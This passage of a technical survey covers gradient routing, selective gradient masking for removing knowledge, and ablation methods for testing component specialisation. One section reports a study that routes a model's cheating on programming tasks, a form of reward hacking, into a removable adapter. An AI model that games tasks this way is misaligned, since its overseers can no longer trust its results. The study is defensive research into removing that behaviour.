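*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that, unlike the previous two, lets a researcher choose which part of a network does which job. The researcher labels some of the training data and decides, for each label, which parts of the network may learn from data with that label. The labels change the backward pass but not the forward pass.

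For each example, the researcher gives a weight α to every link from one intermediate result v to a later one u. The slope at v is then

routed slope at v = sum over u of α(v, u) × (routed slope at u) × (∂u/∂v)

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training, and an α of 0 blocks the link. In practice a mask on the outputs of a few layers is enough, and a stop-gradient implements it in a few lines:

```
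for each layer, with this example's mask m:
    a = layer(x)
    x = m * a + (1 - m) * stop_gradient(a)
```

If a is 4, the next layer receives 4 whether m is 0 or 1. But the gradient of the new x with respect to a equals m, so when m is 0, no gradient from the example reaches the parameters that produce a through this path.

The first demonstration used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and redraws the image from that list. Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16, with a penalty on large values to encourage the halves to specialise. They then trained a new decoder on each half alone. The decoder trained on the second half could redraw 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. Separating the training data alone would probably not have done this, because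 an ordinary autoencoder that had seen only five of the digits could also redraw the other five with little error.

For language models, the method has three steps. Cloud and colleagues tested it on a small model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove its ability to predict stories about forests and trees.

1. Expand: add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Route: train the model from scratch, but on selected words in the forest stories, slow down or even reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers.
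3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train briefly on other stories to repair the damage.

When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this method removed more of the ability than filtering (training a model without the labelled stories), but performance on non-forest stories was worse. Another design, DEMix, used two sub-networks per layer, one for forest stories and one for everything else, with only one active at a time. Ablating the forest sub-network worked only when every forest story was labelled, because otherwise the general sub-network also learned about forests from the unlabelled stories.

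Cloud and colleagues attribute the difference to a process they call absorption. The new neurons learn about forests from labelled stories. They are also active on unlabelled stories, where they reduce the prediction error and so leave the original neurons less to learn. DEMix would have switched them off on those stories. If this explanation is right, sharing activations at run time helped to keep the learning separate, and DEMix did worse despite its greater isolation because its division depended entirely on the labels.

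Cloud and colleagues' test on a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, is harder to interpret. They routed 20 words related to virology to a small region. Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so at that point the region was important but not selective for biology. They then repaired the model with a little general training and retrained it on two biology examples. After this, the loss was still 0.18 higher for biology and 0.03 higher for web text. This suggests some localisation, but the selectivity appeared only after other parts of the network had changed.

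### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter variant. Selective Gradient Masking reserves a few attention heads (units that move information between words) and a few ordinary neurons in every layer for the knowledge to be removed. These are the forget parameters, and all others are the retain parameters. The treatment of each text depends on its label:

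| Text | Forward pass | Parameters that learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as the target topic | Whole network | Forget only |
| Labelled as other topics | Forget parameters set to zero | Retain only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Both |

After training, the researcher permanently sets the forget parameters to zero. The second row prepares the network for this by training it to work without them.

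The main change from the 2024 method is that Shilov and colleagues mask gradients at the parameters instead of at activations. They compute every gradient as usual and discard those of the retain parameters just before the update. Blocking a gradient at an activation, as the earlier method does, also cuts off everything earlier in the chain, including parameters that should learn, and still allows updates to some weights that should not get them.

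They tested this by training a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removing its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, the forget part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons. They treated 10% of the articles on other topics as labelled and the rest as unlabelled. They compared the model with two others trained on filtered text. The weak filter removed articles classed as biology, and the strict filter also removed those on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

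Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so Shilov and colleagues converted them into compute penalties. A penalty of 95% means an unfiltered model would have reached the same loss with 95% less computation.

| Model | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

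Some figures are negative because the filtered models were trained on more general text with the saved computation. For masking, the paper gives the general penalty as 5% in one place and 6% in another. Masking removed the most biology knowledge and did less harm to related subjects than the strict filter, but it was the only method that made the model worse at general knowledge.

The knowledge was also slow to return. Shilov and colleagues trained each model on biology again until it matched an unfiltered one. This took 350 steps after masking or strict filtering, and 325 after weak filtering. A model that had learned biology normally and then undergone RMU, a standard unlearning method, needed only 50.

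A claim of specialisation also depends on what the network could do before ablation. In the main experiment, the complete network already had a penalty of 85% on biology. It had never learned the subject properly, presumably because only a small part of it could learn from biology articles. In a looser version, Shilov and colleagues enlarged the forget part to 256 neurons per layer and let biology articles update some shared parameters, including the table that turns word fragments into numbers. The penalty was then 30% before ablation and 88% after. This version removes less, but it is better evidence that the component had a function, because the network was reasonably good at biology until it lost the component.

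### Unlabelled data

The practical case for masking rests on text that nobody has labelled correctly. To measure its effect, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, tried to remove the Spanish, and left a known share of the Spanish stories unlabelled. They defined leakage as

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training)

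With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After ablation, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, but it was higher in smaller models.

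Absorption would explain this, and Shilov and colleagues looked for it in the gradients. They fed the trained network test stories with no masks and divided the size of each gradient by the size of the parameters it would change. Spanish stories mainly affected the forget part and English stories the retain part, as absorption predicts. But the retain part received gradients of similar size from both languages, which fits poorly with such low leakage. They suggest that the direction of the gradients also matters. They took these measurements on a network trained with complete labels, so the test shows how an already divided network responds to unlabelled text, not how the division forms when labels are missing.

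Later work has repeated the result, but the explanation for it is less well established. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with a shared core and one small removable module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With full labels, models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters came close to matching separate models trained on filtered data, using a fifth of the training compute. With half the labels missing, an 800-million-parameter model retained less knowledge of the removed subjects than a filtered model did. Its loss on those subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model's loss matched that of an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Roland and colleagues attribute this to absorption but leave a direct test of that explanation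 to future work.

However, the evidence is weaker in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, where Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) routed cheating on programming tasks into one of two small add-on networks, or adapters. Gradient sizes did not separate strongly by adapter in exploratory experiments, and they call their evidence for absorption weak.

The main experiment by Ward and colleagues included a control needed to test for specialisation, in which they trained the same two adapters without routing. When they removed one, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts, so the adapters had not divided the work. With routing, removing one almost eliminated cheating. The difference came from controlling which examples could update the second set of parameters, not just from having a second set.

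An effect can also be wrongly attributed to a mask. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) examined a method that makes an image classifier forget one class by updating only the weights selected by a mask. It reports that using random masks or no mask changed the network in much the same way as using the chosen mask. Even without a mask, about 92% of the gradient's squared norm was in the last layers. When learning is concentrated in one region, comparing the chosen mask with a random one can show whether the chosen mask caused the concentration.

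### Leaks and duplicates

Masking controls which data a component learns from, but the component still receives activations from the rest of the network. When a network with Selective Gradient Masking processes a biology article, the forget neurons use activations from the retain neurons, and later retain neurons use activations from the forget neurons. The forget neurons may hold only a small correction to what the rest of the network computes about biology. Ablating them would then harm performance on biology, even though they could do very little alone. Blocking gradients has similar limits in reinforcement learning, where an actor's features held more information about value after the critic's gradient no longer reached them.

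Knowledge that a model has already learned is even harder to confine. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied routing to language models that had finished their initial training. They added new experts, let only these learn from hazardous texts, and trained the original experts on general texts without the new ones. In one model, removing the new experts lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed a general-knowledge score by less than 3. But some hazardous knowledge remained in the original experts and in shared parameters that the procedure never updates, so Jin and colleagues then applied a light round of conventional unlearning to the parameters they kept. After further ordinary training, the resulting model's score on hazardous biology rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the best rival method's score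 went from 44.1% back to 78.3%. This large advantage can't be attributed to removal alone, because the model had also undergone unlearning.

Components can fail to specialise even when nothing leaks between them. If two copies of the earlier network with one parameter w both start at w = 1 and train on the same example, they stay identical at every step, although they share no parameters, gradients or activations. Larger networks with different random starting points would have different weights, but they might still do the same job. Similarly, if two autoencoders like the one that could redraw digits it had never seen were each trained on their own five digits, they would overlap in most of what they can do. Roland and colleagues also cite Golechha and colleagues (2025), who trained networks to form non-interacting clusters and found no increase in task specialisation.

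### What isolation can and cannot prove

Isolation can rule out specific kinds of influence between components. If a checker receives only the solver's final answer, its verdict on that answer cannot depend on working that the solver discarded. If no gradient from the checking loss ever reached the solver, any skill the solver has at checking came from somewhere else, such as its original training or the solving task. These conclusions follow from how the system is built and require no probe or benchmark, but they hold only if every link between the components has been found. Text is one such link, because a solver that trains on the checker's written comments can learn from the checker without receiving its gradient.

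Isolation can also support a causal claim if there is a control with the same parts and data but no isolation. Ward and colleagues used unrouted adapters as this control, and Tomoda and colleagues used runs without the penalty. In both studies, the parts took on different functions only when routing or the penalty separated them.

Isolation cannot show that a component has its own function, because a duplicate or an idle group of neurons can be just as isolated as a specialist. A lack of isolation is not evidence against specialisation either, since the highly selective language neurons that Han and colleagues ablated were in ordinary models, where nothing separated them from the other neurons.

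## Measuring what ablation of a component removes

An isolated component may be unused or redundant, so a researcher still has to test whether the network depends on it. Ablation can do this, but the measured damage can vary severalfold with the value that replaces the component's activity, and removing an important component sometimes does no visible harm.

### The procedure

An ablation test for specialisation has five steps:

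1. Choose the component, using data that the test itself will not use.
2. Choose the tasks, including some that the component should have nothing to do with.
3. Run the network on every task while replacing the component's activity. Leave everything else as it is.
4. Record how far performance falls on every task.
5. Do the same with many random components of the same size from the same layer.

The first step guards against choosing a component because of a chance result. Suppose accuracy after ablation is near 50% and each task has 100 questions, giving each measurement a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Among 1,000 components, the largest error would typically exceed 15 points, and a researcher who picked the most striking result might well pick that component. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore separate exploratory experiments,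 which search for parts that matter, from confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis about them. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, separated exploration from confirmation by choosing candidates from the stored weights alone. They listed every direction that promotes or suppresses words for truth or falsity, and did not revise the list once the interventions began.

Ablating random components of the same size shows how much harm any ablation of that size would do. If ablating 50 chosen neurons lowers the score on task 1 by 10 points more than on task 2, but ablating many random sets of 50 does the same, then task 1 is probably just more fragile. Matching size and layer is only a minimum, because ablating an important component usually does more damage than ablating a random one of the same size. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used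 a stricter control for a set of three attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. From 5,000 random sets of three, they kept the 16 that best matched the chosen set in depth, harm to the task and overall change to the model's output.

The measurements also need to come before any further training. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) found in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* that a damaged image classifier regained most of its lost accuracy after one round of retraining, even when they had removed up to 80% of a layer's filters.

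### What to put in the component's place

Researchers commonly use four replacements, and each answers a different question.

| Replacement | What the component outputs | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 on every input | How well does the network do if the component sends nothing? |
| Mean | Its average over a reference set of inputs | How well does it do if the component's output stops varying? |
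| Resampling | Its activity on another, randomly chosen input | How well does it do if the component describes the wrong input? |
| Optimised constant | The fixed value that does the least harm | How well can the rest of the network do without information from the component? |

Li and Janson (2024) proposed the last of these in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They divide the damage from any replacement into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the new value itself, which can make the network treat the input as a different one, or as something unlike anything in its training data.

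For example, suppose a component's output always lies between 9 and 11, and the next layer subtracts 10 and uses the result. That result is normally between −1 and 1. Zero ablation changes it to −10, and the layer's response to that value reveals little about what the layer normally does. Mean ablation changes it to 0, which is harmless here. But if another component always outputs either 0 or 10, with a mean of 5, mean ablation also gives later layers a value they never normally receive.

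Li and Janson find their constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent to reduce the damage. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement draws a new constant each time, and the average damage from these constants can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Any damage beyond that must therefore come from spoofing.

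The test used GPT-2 small and a naming task, in which the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the other name. For the median component, replacing its output with the optimised constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as replacing it with the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling it. By this measure, roughly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component did not come from losing the information it carried.

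An optimised constant can mislead tests of specialisation if the researcher fits a separate one for each task. Each constant contains no information about individual inputs, but it may still give later layers information about the task. A component that signals the task would then look useless. A mean taken over one task's inputs has the same problem. Using a single replacement value for all tasks avoids it.

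Zero ablation can also make an unselective component look selective. Ahmad and colleagues place every replacement on one scale, which they call the dose. For a matched pair of true and false statements, let m be the midpoint of the component's two activities, and let Δ be its activity on the opposite statement minus its activity on the present one. Replacing the activity with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

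A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 inserts the signal for the opposite statement. Suppose the activity is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m is 4. On the true statement, Δ is −4, and setting the activity to zero gives a dose of −2, a misleading signal twice as strong as a full swap. On the false statement, Δ is 4 and the dose is +2, which doubles the correct signal. Zero ablation would therefore harm performance on true statements and might improve it on false ones, although the component carries information about both. Setting the activity to the mean, 4, gives a dose of 0 on both statements. In real models, Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation had a dose near zero only on average, and some pairs got much larger doses.

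Resampling uses values that the component actually produces, but they may not fit the rest of the network's activity. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a pair of numbers that always stays within a circle, here of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural states, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. In the paper's experiments, three widely used intervention methods all produced unnatural activity of this kind. Such activity is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can make results misleading if it activates pathways that are inactive on natural inputs.

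Which components appear to matter can therefore depend on what replaces them. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a reduced model needed more components to perform well when zeros replaced the missing ones than when their mean values did. A selective drop in performance that appears under several replacements is better evidence of specialisation than one that appears only when zeros are used.

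### Ablation as a coarse case of causal abstraction

Even with a good replacement, ablation shows that a network uses a component but not what the component represents. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) makes this limit precise. In its framework, an explanation of a network is a small causal model with a few variables and a rule for computing each one from the others. The researcher matches each variable to a part of the network. The explanation holds if changing a variable and changing the matching part always have the same effect on the output. In practice, researchers measure how often the effects agree.

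For ablation, the small model has only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the component is intact. The only possible intervention is to turn off the switch, and the only prediction is that some ability gets worse. Ablation is therefore a coarse special case of causal abstraction, because no variable represents the information in the component.

An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another chosen input. This allows more specific predictions than ablation. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one component holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and saves the component's activity, which should represent 9. They then run the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and insert the saved activity. If the hypothesis is right, the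 network will output 12 (9 + 3), whereas ablation could show only that it no longer outputs 6.

The chosen input also determines which information changes. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Ablating a component might prevent this completion because the component carries the landmark, the language of the sentence, or the fact that the answer is a place. Inserting activity from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the rest. For a checker, the equivalent experiment would insert the component's activity from a run on a faulty solution into a run on the corrected version. If the component registers errors, the verdict should change from correct to incorrect.

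This precision means that a component that does the same thing on both inputs will show no effect, however much the network depends on it. For example, swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre will not find a component that registers only that the answer is a place, but ablation may.

### The ablation effect matrix

An ablation effect matrix has a row for each ablated component and a column for each task, and each cell gives the performance lost. Suppose the losses, in percentage points, are:

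| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove A | 30 | 3 |
| Remove B | 4 | 25 |

Removing A costs 27 points more on task 1 than on task 2. Removing B costs 21 points less on task 1 than on task 2. The interaction is the difference between these two differences:

(30 − 3) − (4 − 25) = 27 + 21 = 48

Now suppose the losses are:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove A | 30 | 28 |
| Remove B | 5 | 4 |

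The interaction is (30 − 28) − (5 − 4) = 1. A is much more important than B, but neither is selective. A test on task 1 alone would have given nearly the same result for both matrices, because ablating A lowers the score by 30 points in each and ablating B lowers it by 4 or 5.

The interaction also removes some differences between tasks. If any damage lowers the score on task 1 by 10 points more than on task 2, those 10 points appear in both brackets and cancel. But the interaction may not show which component is responsible. Losses of 48, 0, 0 and 0 also give 48, even though ablating B has no effect on either task, so a report should include the whole matrix. Even a large interaction does not by itself establish separate modules, because it only measures the effects of damage.

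Meyes and colleagues measured such effects in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with 20 units in its first hidden layer and an accuracy of 94.6%. Removing unit 12 lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points. The loss was over 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, around 30 on 6 and 8, and under 10 on the rest. Removing unit 19 lowered overall accuracy by only 11.6 points, but nearly all of the loss was on the digit 1. Unit 12 was thus almost four times as important to overall accuracy, but unit 19 was more selective. Removing a unit sometimes improved recognition of a digit. For example, removing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

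In a larger example, *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) examined networks that locate and name objects in a picture. The researchers set a random share of each component's weights to zero and averaged the results over 100 random choices. In DETR, the oldest network, zeroing half the weights in the encoder's attention layers, which build up features of the image, lowered the score for locating objects by 39 points and the score for naming them by 29. Doing the same to a set of learned vectors that the decoder takes as input lowered the scores by 9 and about 5. The interaction is about 6 points, small next to the losses from the first component.

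These figures also show two difficulties in reading a matrix. The locating score measures how well boxes overlap, while the naming score measures whether labels are correct, so points on the two scores are not equivalent. The pattern can also change with the amount of damage. In the attention layers that pass image features to the decoder, locating got steadily worse as Hütten and colleagues zeroed more weights, while naming held up until they had zeroed half. Testing only one level of damage could have made these layers look more or less selective, depending on the level chosen.

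### Redundancy

A component can contribute to a task even if its cell is near zero. Suppose A and B can both do task 1 and the network needs only one of them. Removing either one alone would not lower the score, so both would look irrelevant, but removing both might lower it by 80 points.

Joint ablation reveals this by comparing the damage from removing both components with the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Here the difference is 80 − 0 − 0 = 80. If A and B had each contributed 40 points independently, it would be 80 − 40 − 40 = 0. Meyes and colleagues found that removing pairs of units did more damage than the sum of the separate removals, which they attribute to redundancy. Identical copies of a model would be an extreme case, since the remaining copies can often make up for the loss of one.

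The number of combinations grows quickly, and Shapley values summarise them in one number per component. Using the formula in *Neuron Shapley* (2020), with n components, the value of component i is

φᵢ = (1/n) × sum over S of [V(S and i) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

Here S is any set of the other components, V(S) is the performance with only S intact, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. For each set size, the formula averages the gain from adding i, and then it averages those results over all sizes. In the redundant pair, A adds 80 points when nothing else is present and 0 when B is present, so its value is 40, and so is B's.

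Shapley values therefore credit contributions that single ablations miss, but they don't show whether components are redundant. Two components that each supply 40 points independently also get a value of 40 each, and only the joint ablation distinguishes the two cases. A researcher can compute Shapley values for each task and use them in the matrix instead of single-ablation results.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, did this for neurons and digits. Digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9, depended on many of the same neurons. They also removed the 40 neurons with the highest values from networks of 200 neurons. Accuracy fell to chance in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but only to 50% in networks trained without it. This suggests that the remaining neurons could compensate better for the loss when there was no penalty.

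The exact calculation is rarely practical because even 20 components form over a million sets, so researchers estimate the values from a sample. Many of those sets leave out most of the components, which makes the network's activity even less like anything in training than it is after a single ablation.

### Self-repair

Other components can also change what they do within the same run after an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that removing one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and might be expected to encourage backups. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70% of the original effect. At that rate, ablating a component that raised the score of the right answer by 10 would lower the score by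 only about 3.

Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), found the same phenomenon in several families of models when they removed single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was generally incomplete, but it varied greatly between inputs and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

Self-repair can therefore distort selectivity as well as importance. Suppose a component contributes 30 points on each of two tasks, but when it is ablated, other components restore 70% of the loss on task 1 and none on task 2. Its row in the matrix would show losses of 9 and 30 points, so it would look specialised for task 2.

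Gong and colleagues measured how much single-stage ablation can miss on the naming task in GPT-2 small. Three heads play a large part in supplying the right name, and earlier research had identified eight backup heads. Removing the three main heads lowered the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The damage from removing all eleven heads was 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects.

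To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues give each remaining head a score:

growth = (effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

A backup has a large score, while a head equally important in both conditions scores zero. The known backups outranked other heads in 94% of comparisons, against 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing the 16 matched sets instead of the main heads lowered the 94% figure to about 40%, so the result depended on which heads were missing, not just on the amount of damage.

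They then tested whether the backups caused the repair. After removing the main heads, they froze the eight known backups at their outputs from the intact model, and the preference for the right name fell by a further 0.57. Without help from these backups, removing the main heads would have lowered the preference by about 0.85, three times the measured drop. The growth score is a weaker guide to repair elsewhere. Across twelve cases covering four mechanisms, it agreed with the measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

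The term self-repair suggests that a backup switches on when something breaks. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the response is already present in the intact model. They studied four language models that judge statements true or false, and in each they found one or two neurons, the core, responsible for just over half of the verdict. Many other directions pushed against the verdict in proportion to the core's signal. Their contribution follows a straight line:

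contribution = own + γ × dose

Here own is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal. γ is negative for a direction that opposes the core, which the paper calls a counterweight. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model, where the dose is 1, the direction contributes −2. When the core's signal is removed, the dose is 0 and the direction contributes +1. A researcher who compared only these two conditions would see the direction switch from opposing to supporting, although the same rule produces both values.

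Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The main experiments cover only one task and one word of output, but on the naming task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. The results of Gong and colleagues are compatible with this account, because the backups already contributed in the intact model and their response grew gradually as more main heads were removed.

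Under either explanation, ablating only the main component understates what it does, but the explanations differ on the backup's function. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the apparent repair is the backup head's ordinary balancing of other components, and the head is not specialised for repair.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary, meaning whether the network can't do the task without it. A sufficiency test checks whether the component is enough to produce or restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a patching experiment for each. Noising tests necessity by inserting activity from a corrupted input into a normal run to see what breaks. Denoising tests sufficiency by inserting activity from a normal run into a corrupted one to see what recovers.

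The two experiments can give opposite answers about the same component, depending on how it combines with others.

| How A and B combine | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The network needs both | Behaviour breaks | No recovery |
| Either one is enough | No effect | Behaviour recovers |

Denoising can therefore find redundant components that ablation misses. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that the two methods can also produce effects of different sizes without redundancy. In its model, a component contributes its activity times a weight to the output. If the weight is 2, and the activity is 1 on the present input and 6 on the input that supplies the patch, removing the component changes the output by 2 × 1 = 2, while patching it changes the output by 2 × (6 − 1) = 10. If the activity on the present input were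 5 instead, removal would change the output by 10 and patching by 2, so neither effect limits the size of the other.

Sufficiency is also easy to overinterpret. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a successful patch does not show that the component is the only mechanism, since other pathways may be just as sufficient. A late component may also restore a behaviour merely by passing on what earlier components computed. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head brings the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved activity already includes the head's contribution.

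A stricter test keeps only the component and ablates everything else. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, used this to test whether a proposed circuit could reproduce a behaviour without the rest of the network. To test for specialisation, the researcher would keep only A and measure performance on every task, then do the same with B. If A is specialised for task 1, keeping only A should preserve performance on task 1 much better than on task 2.

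Failure in this test is hard to interpret because a specialised component may depend on general-purpose parts that process the input or produce the answer, and because replacing nearly everything creates very unnatural activity. Keeping the shared parts in place for both A and B is therefore better.

Gong and colleagues also required that the remaining parts respond to further damage as the full model does. They kept a circuit of heads active, replaced all other heads with their means, and measured the effect of removing the three main heads. For the original circuit, this effect differed from the full model's by 0.47. Adding the eight heads with the highest growth scores reduced the gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave a gap of 0.50. Choosing heads by the size of their effect after the main heads were removed reduced the gap further, to 0.18. But ablating those heads along with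 the main ones disturbed the model's output on unrelated text more than three times as much as ablating the heads chosen by growth score, so they were less selective for the task.

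## What a double dissociation shows

In a double dissociation, ablating component A harms task 1 more than task 2, and ablating component B harms task 2 more than task 1. Neuropsychologists have used this pattern since the 1950s to argue that the mind has separate parts for the two tasks, but networks with no separate part for either task can also produce it.

### Opposite deficits in patients

*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the idea to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Teuber pointed out in 1955 that even if the sense of touch remains normal, the temporal lobes may not be specialised for vision, because vision might just be easier to disrupt than touch. Damage elsewhere that impairs touch and spares vision would count against this explanation, because neither ability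 could then be more fragile in general.

Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) gives the scores of two patients with reading problems who became a standard example of a double dissociation. KT could read aloud all regular words and made-up words, but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "mint". WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. A popular explanation is that readers have two routes from print to speech, one that looks up whole words and another that applies rules for turning letters into sounds. On this account, KT had lost much of the first route, and WB much of the second.

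A single dissociation is a large difference in one patient's performance on two tasks. It can be important when a theory rules it out. In the 1960s, the dominant theory of memory held that information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. A patient known as KF had very poor short-term memory but normal long-term learning, which counted against that theory without the need for a second patient.

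For double dissociations, Davies distinguishes two conditions, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice:

- Within patients: A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and B does better on task 2 than on task 1.
- Between patients: A does better than B on task 1, and B does better than A on task 2.

A weak double dissociation meets only the within-patient condition, while a strong cross-over meets both conditions. KT read made-up words better than WB did (100% against 0%). If WB read irregular words about as well as real words in general, then WB was better than KT at irregular words (about 90% against 47%), and the two patients show a cross-over.

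### How one resource can produce opposite deficits

Shallice showed that a weak double dissociation can be a resource artefact, which can arise when two tasks depend on the same resource but their performance falls at different rates as damage reduces it. Suppose both tasks use the same group of neurons. Accuracy on task 1 stays at 100% until half the neurons are gone, then falls by 4 percentage points for every further 1% removed. Accuracy on task 2 falls from the start, by 1 point for every 1% removed.

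| Neurons removed | Task 1 | Task 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 100% | 70% |
| 75% | 0% | 25% |

The lightly damaged network is 30 points better at task 1, and the heavily damaged network is 25 points better at task 2. The interaction between damage and task is therefore 55 points, although there is only one component. But the lightly damaged network is better at both tasks, so this isn't a cross-over.

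A single resource can't produce a cross-over if having more of it never makes performance worse. One of the two networks must have at least as much of the resource as the other, so it will do at least as well on both tasks. This is why the between-patient condition matters more than whether each patient's better score is in the normal range.

### Ceilings and scales

Accuracy can also misrepresent how much a component contributes. Suppose a network answers correctly when its margin, the evidence for the right answer minus the evidence for the wrong one, is above zero. Every question in task 1 has a margin of 10, and every question in task 2 has a margin of 2. Removing a component that adds 3 to both margins leaves margins of 7 and −1. Accuracy stays at 100% on task 1 and falls to 0% on task 2, so the component looks specialised for task 2 even though it contributed equally to both. If it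 had added 8 to the margin on task 1, it would have contributed more to task 1 than to task 2, but the accuracies would have been the same because the remaining margin of 2 still gives 100% accuracy.

Even when scores are not near the ceiling, the choice of scale can determine whether there is an interaction. If accuracy falls from 80% to 40% on one task and from 20% to 10% on another, the losses are 40 and 10 points, so there is an interaction in points. There is none in ratios, because both scores have halved. If accuracy instead falls from 80% to 60% on the first task and from 40% to 20% on the second, both lose 20 points, so there is no interaction in points. There is one in ratios, because the first score has fallen by a quarter and the second by half.

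A cross-over between two lesions remains after any such change of scale because it depends only on the order of the two lesions' scores within each task. Stretching or compressing a scale doesn't change that order.

*How to discover modules in mind and brain* (Henson, 2011) shows that a cross-over in a single measure, such as response time, can come from one module whose response rises and then falls. Stronger evidence requires two measures and at least three conditions. In a reversed association, a pattern named in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (Dunn and Kirsner, 1988), two measures change in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another.

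An undamaged network can serve as one of the conditions. Suppose the scores are:

| Condition | Task 1 | Task 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 95% | 90% |
| A removed | 50% | 80% |
| B removed | 85% | 40% |

Between the first two rows, both scores fall. Between the last two, the score on task 1 rises and the score on task 2 falls. If both scores depended on one quantity, and each always rose or always fell with it, they would either always move together or always in opposite directions. Here they move together in one case and in opposite directions in the other, so they must depend on at least two quantities.

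The assumption that each score moves in only one direction can fail. Davies describes a network by Christopher Kello and colleagues in which a single setting multiplied the signals entering the hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. Changing this setting after training produced opposite deficits. Lowering it made the network better at new items than at exceptions to the rules, and raising it did the reverse.

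### Lesioned networks

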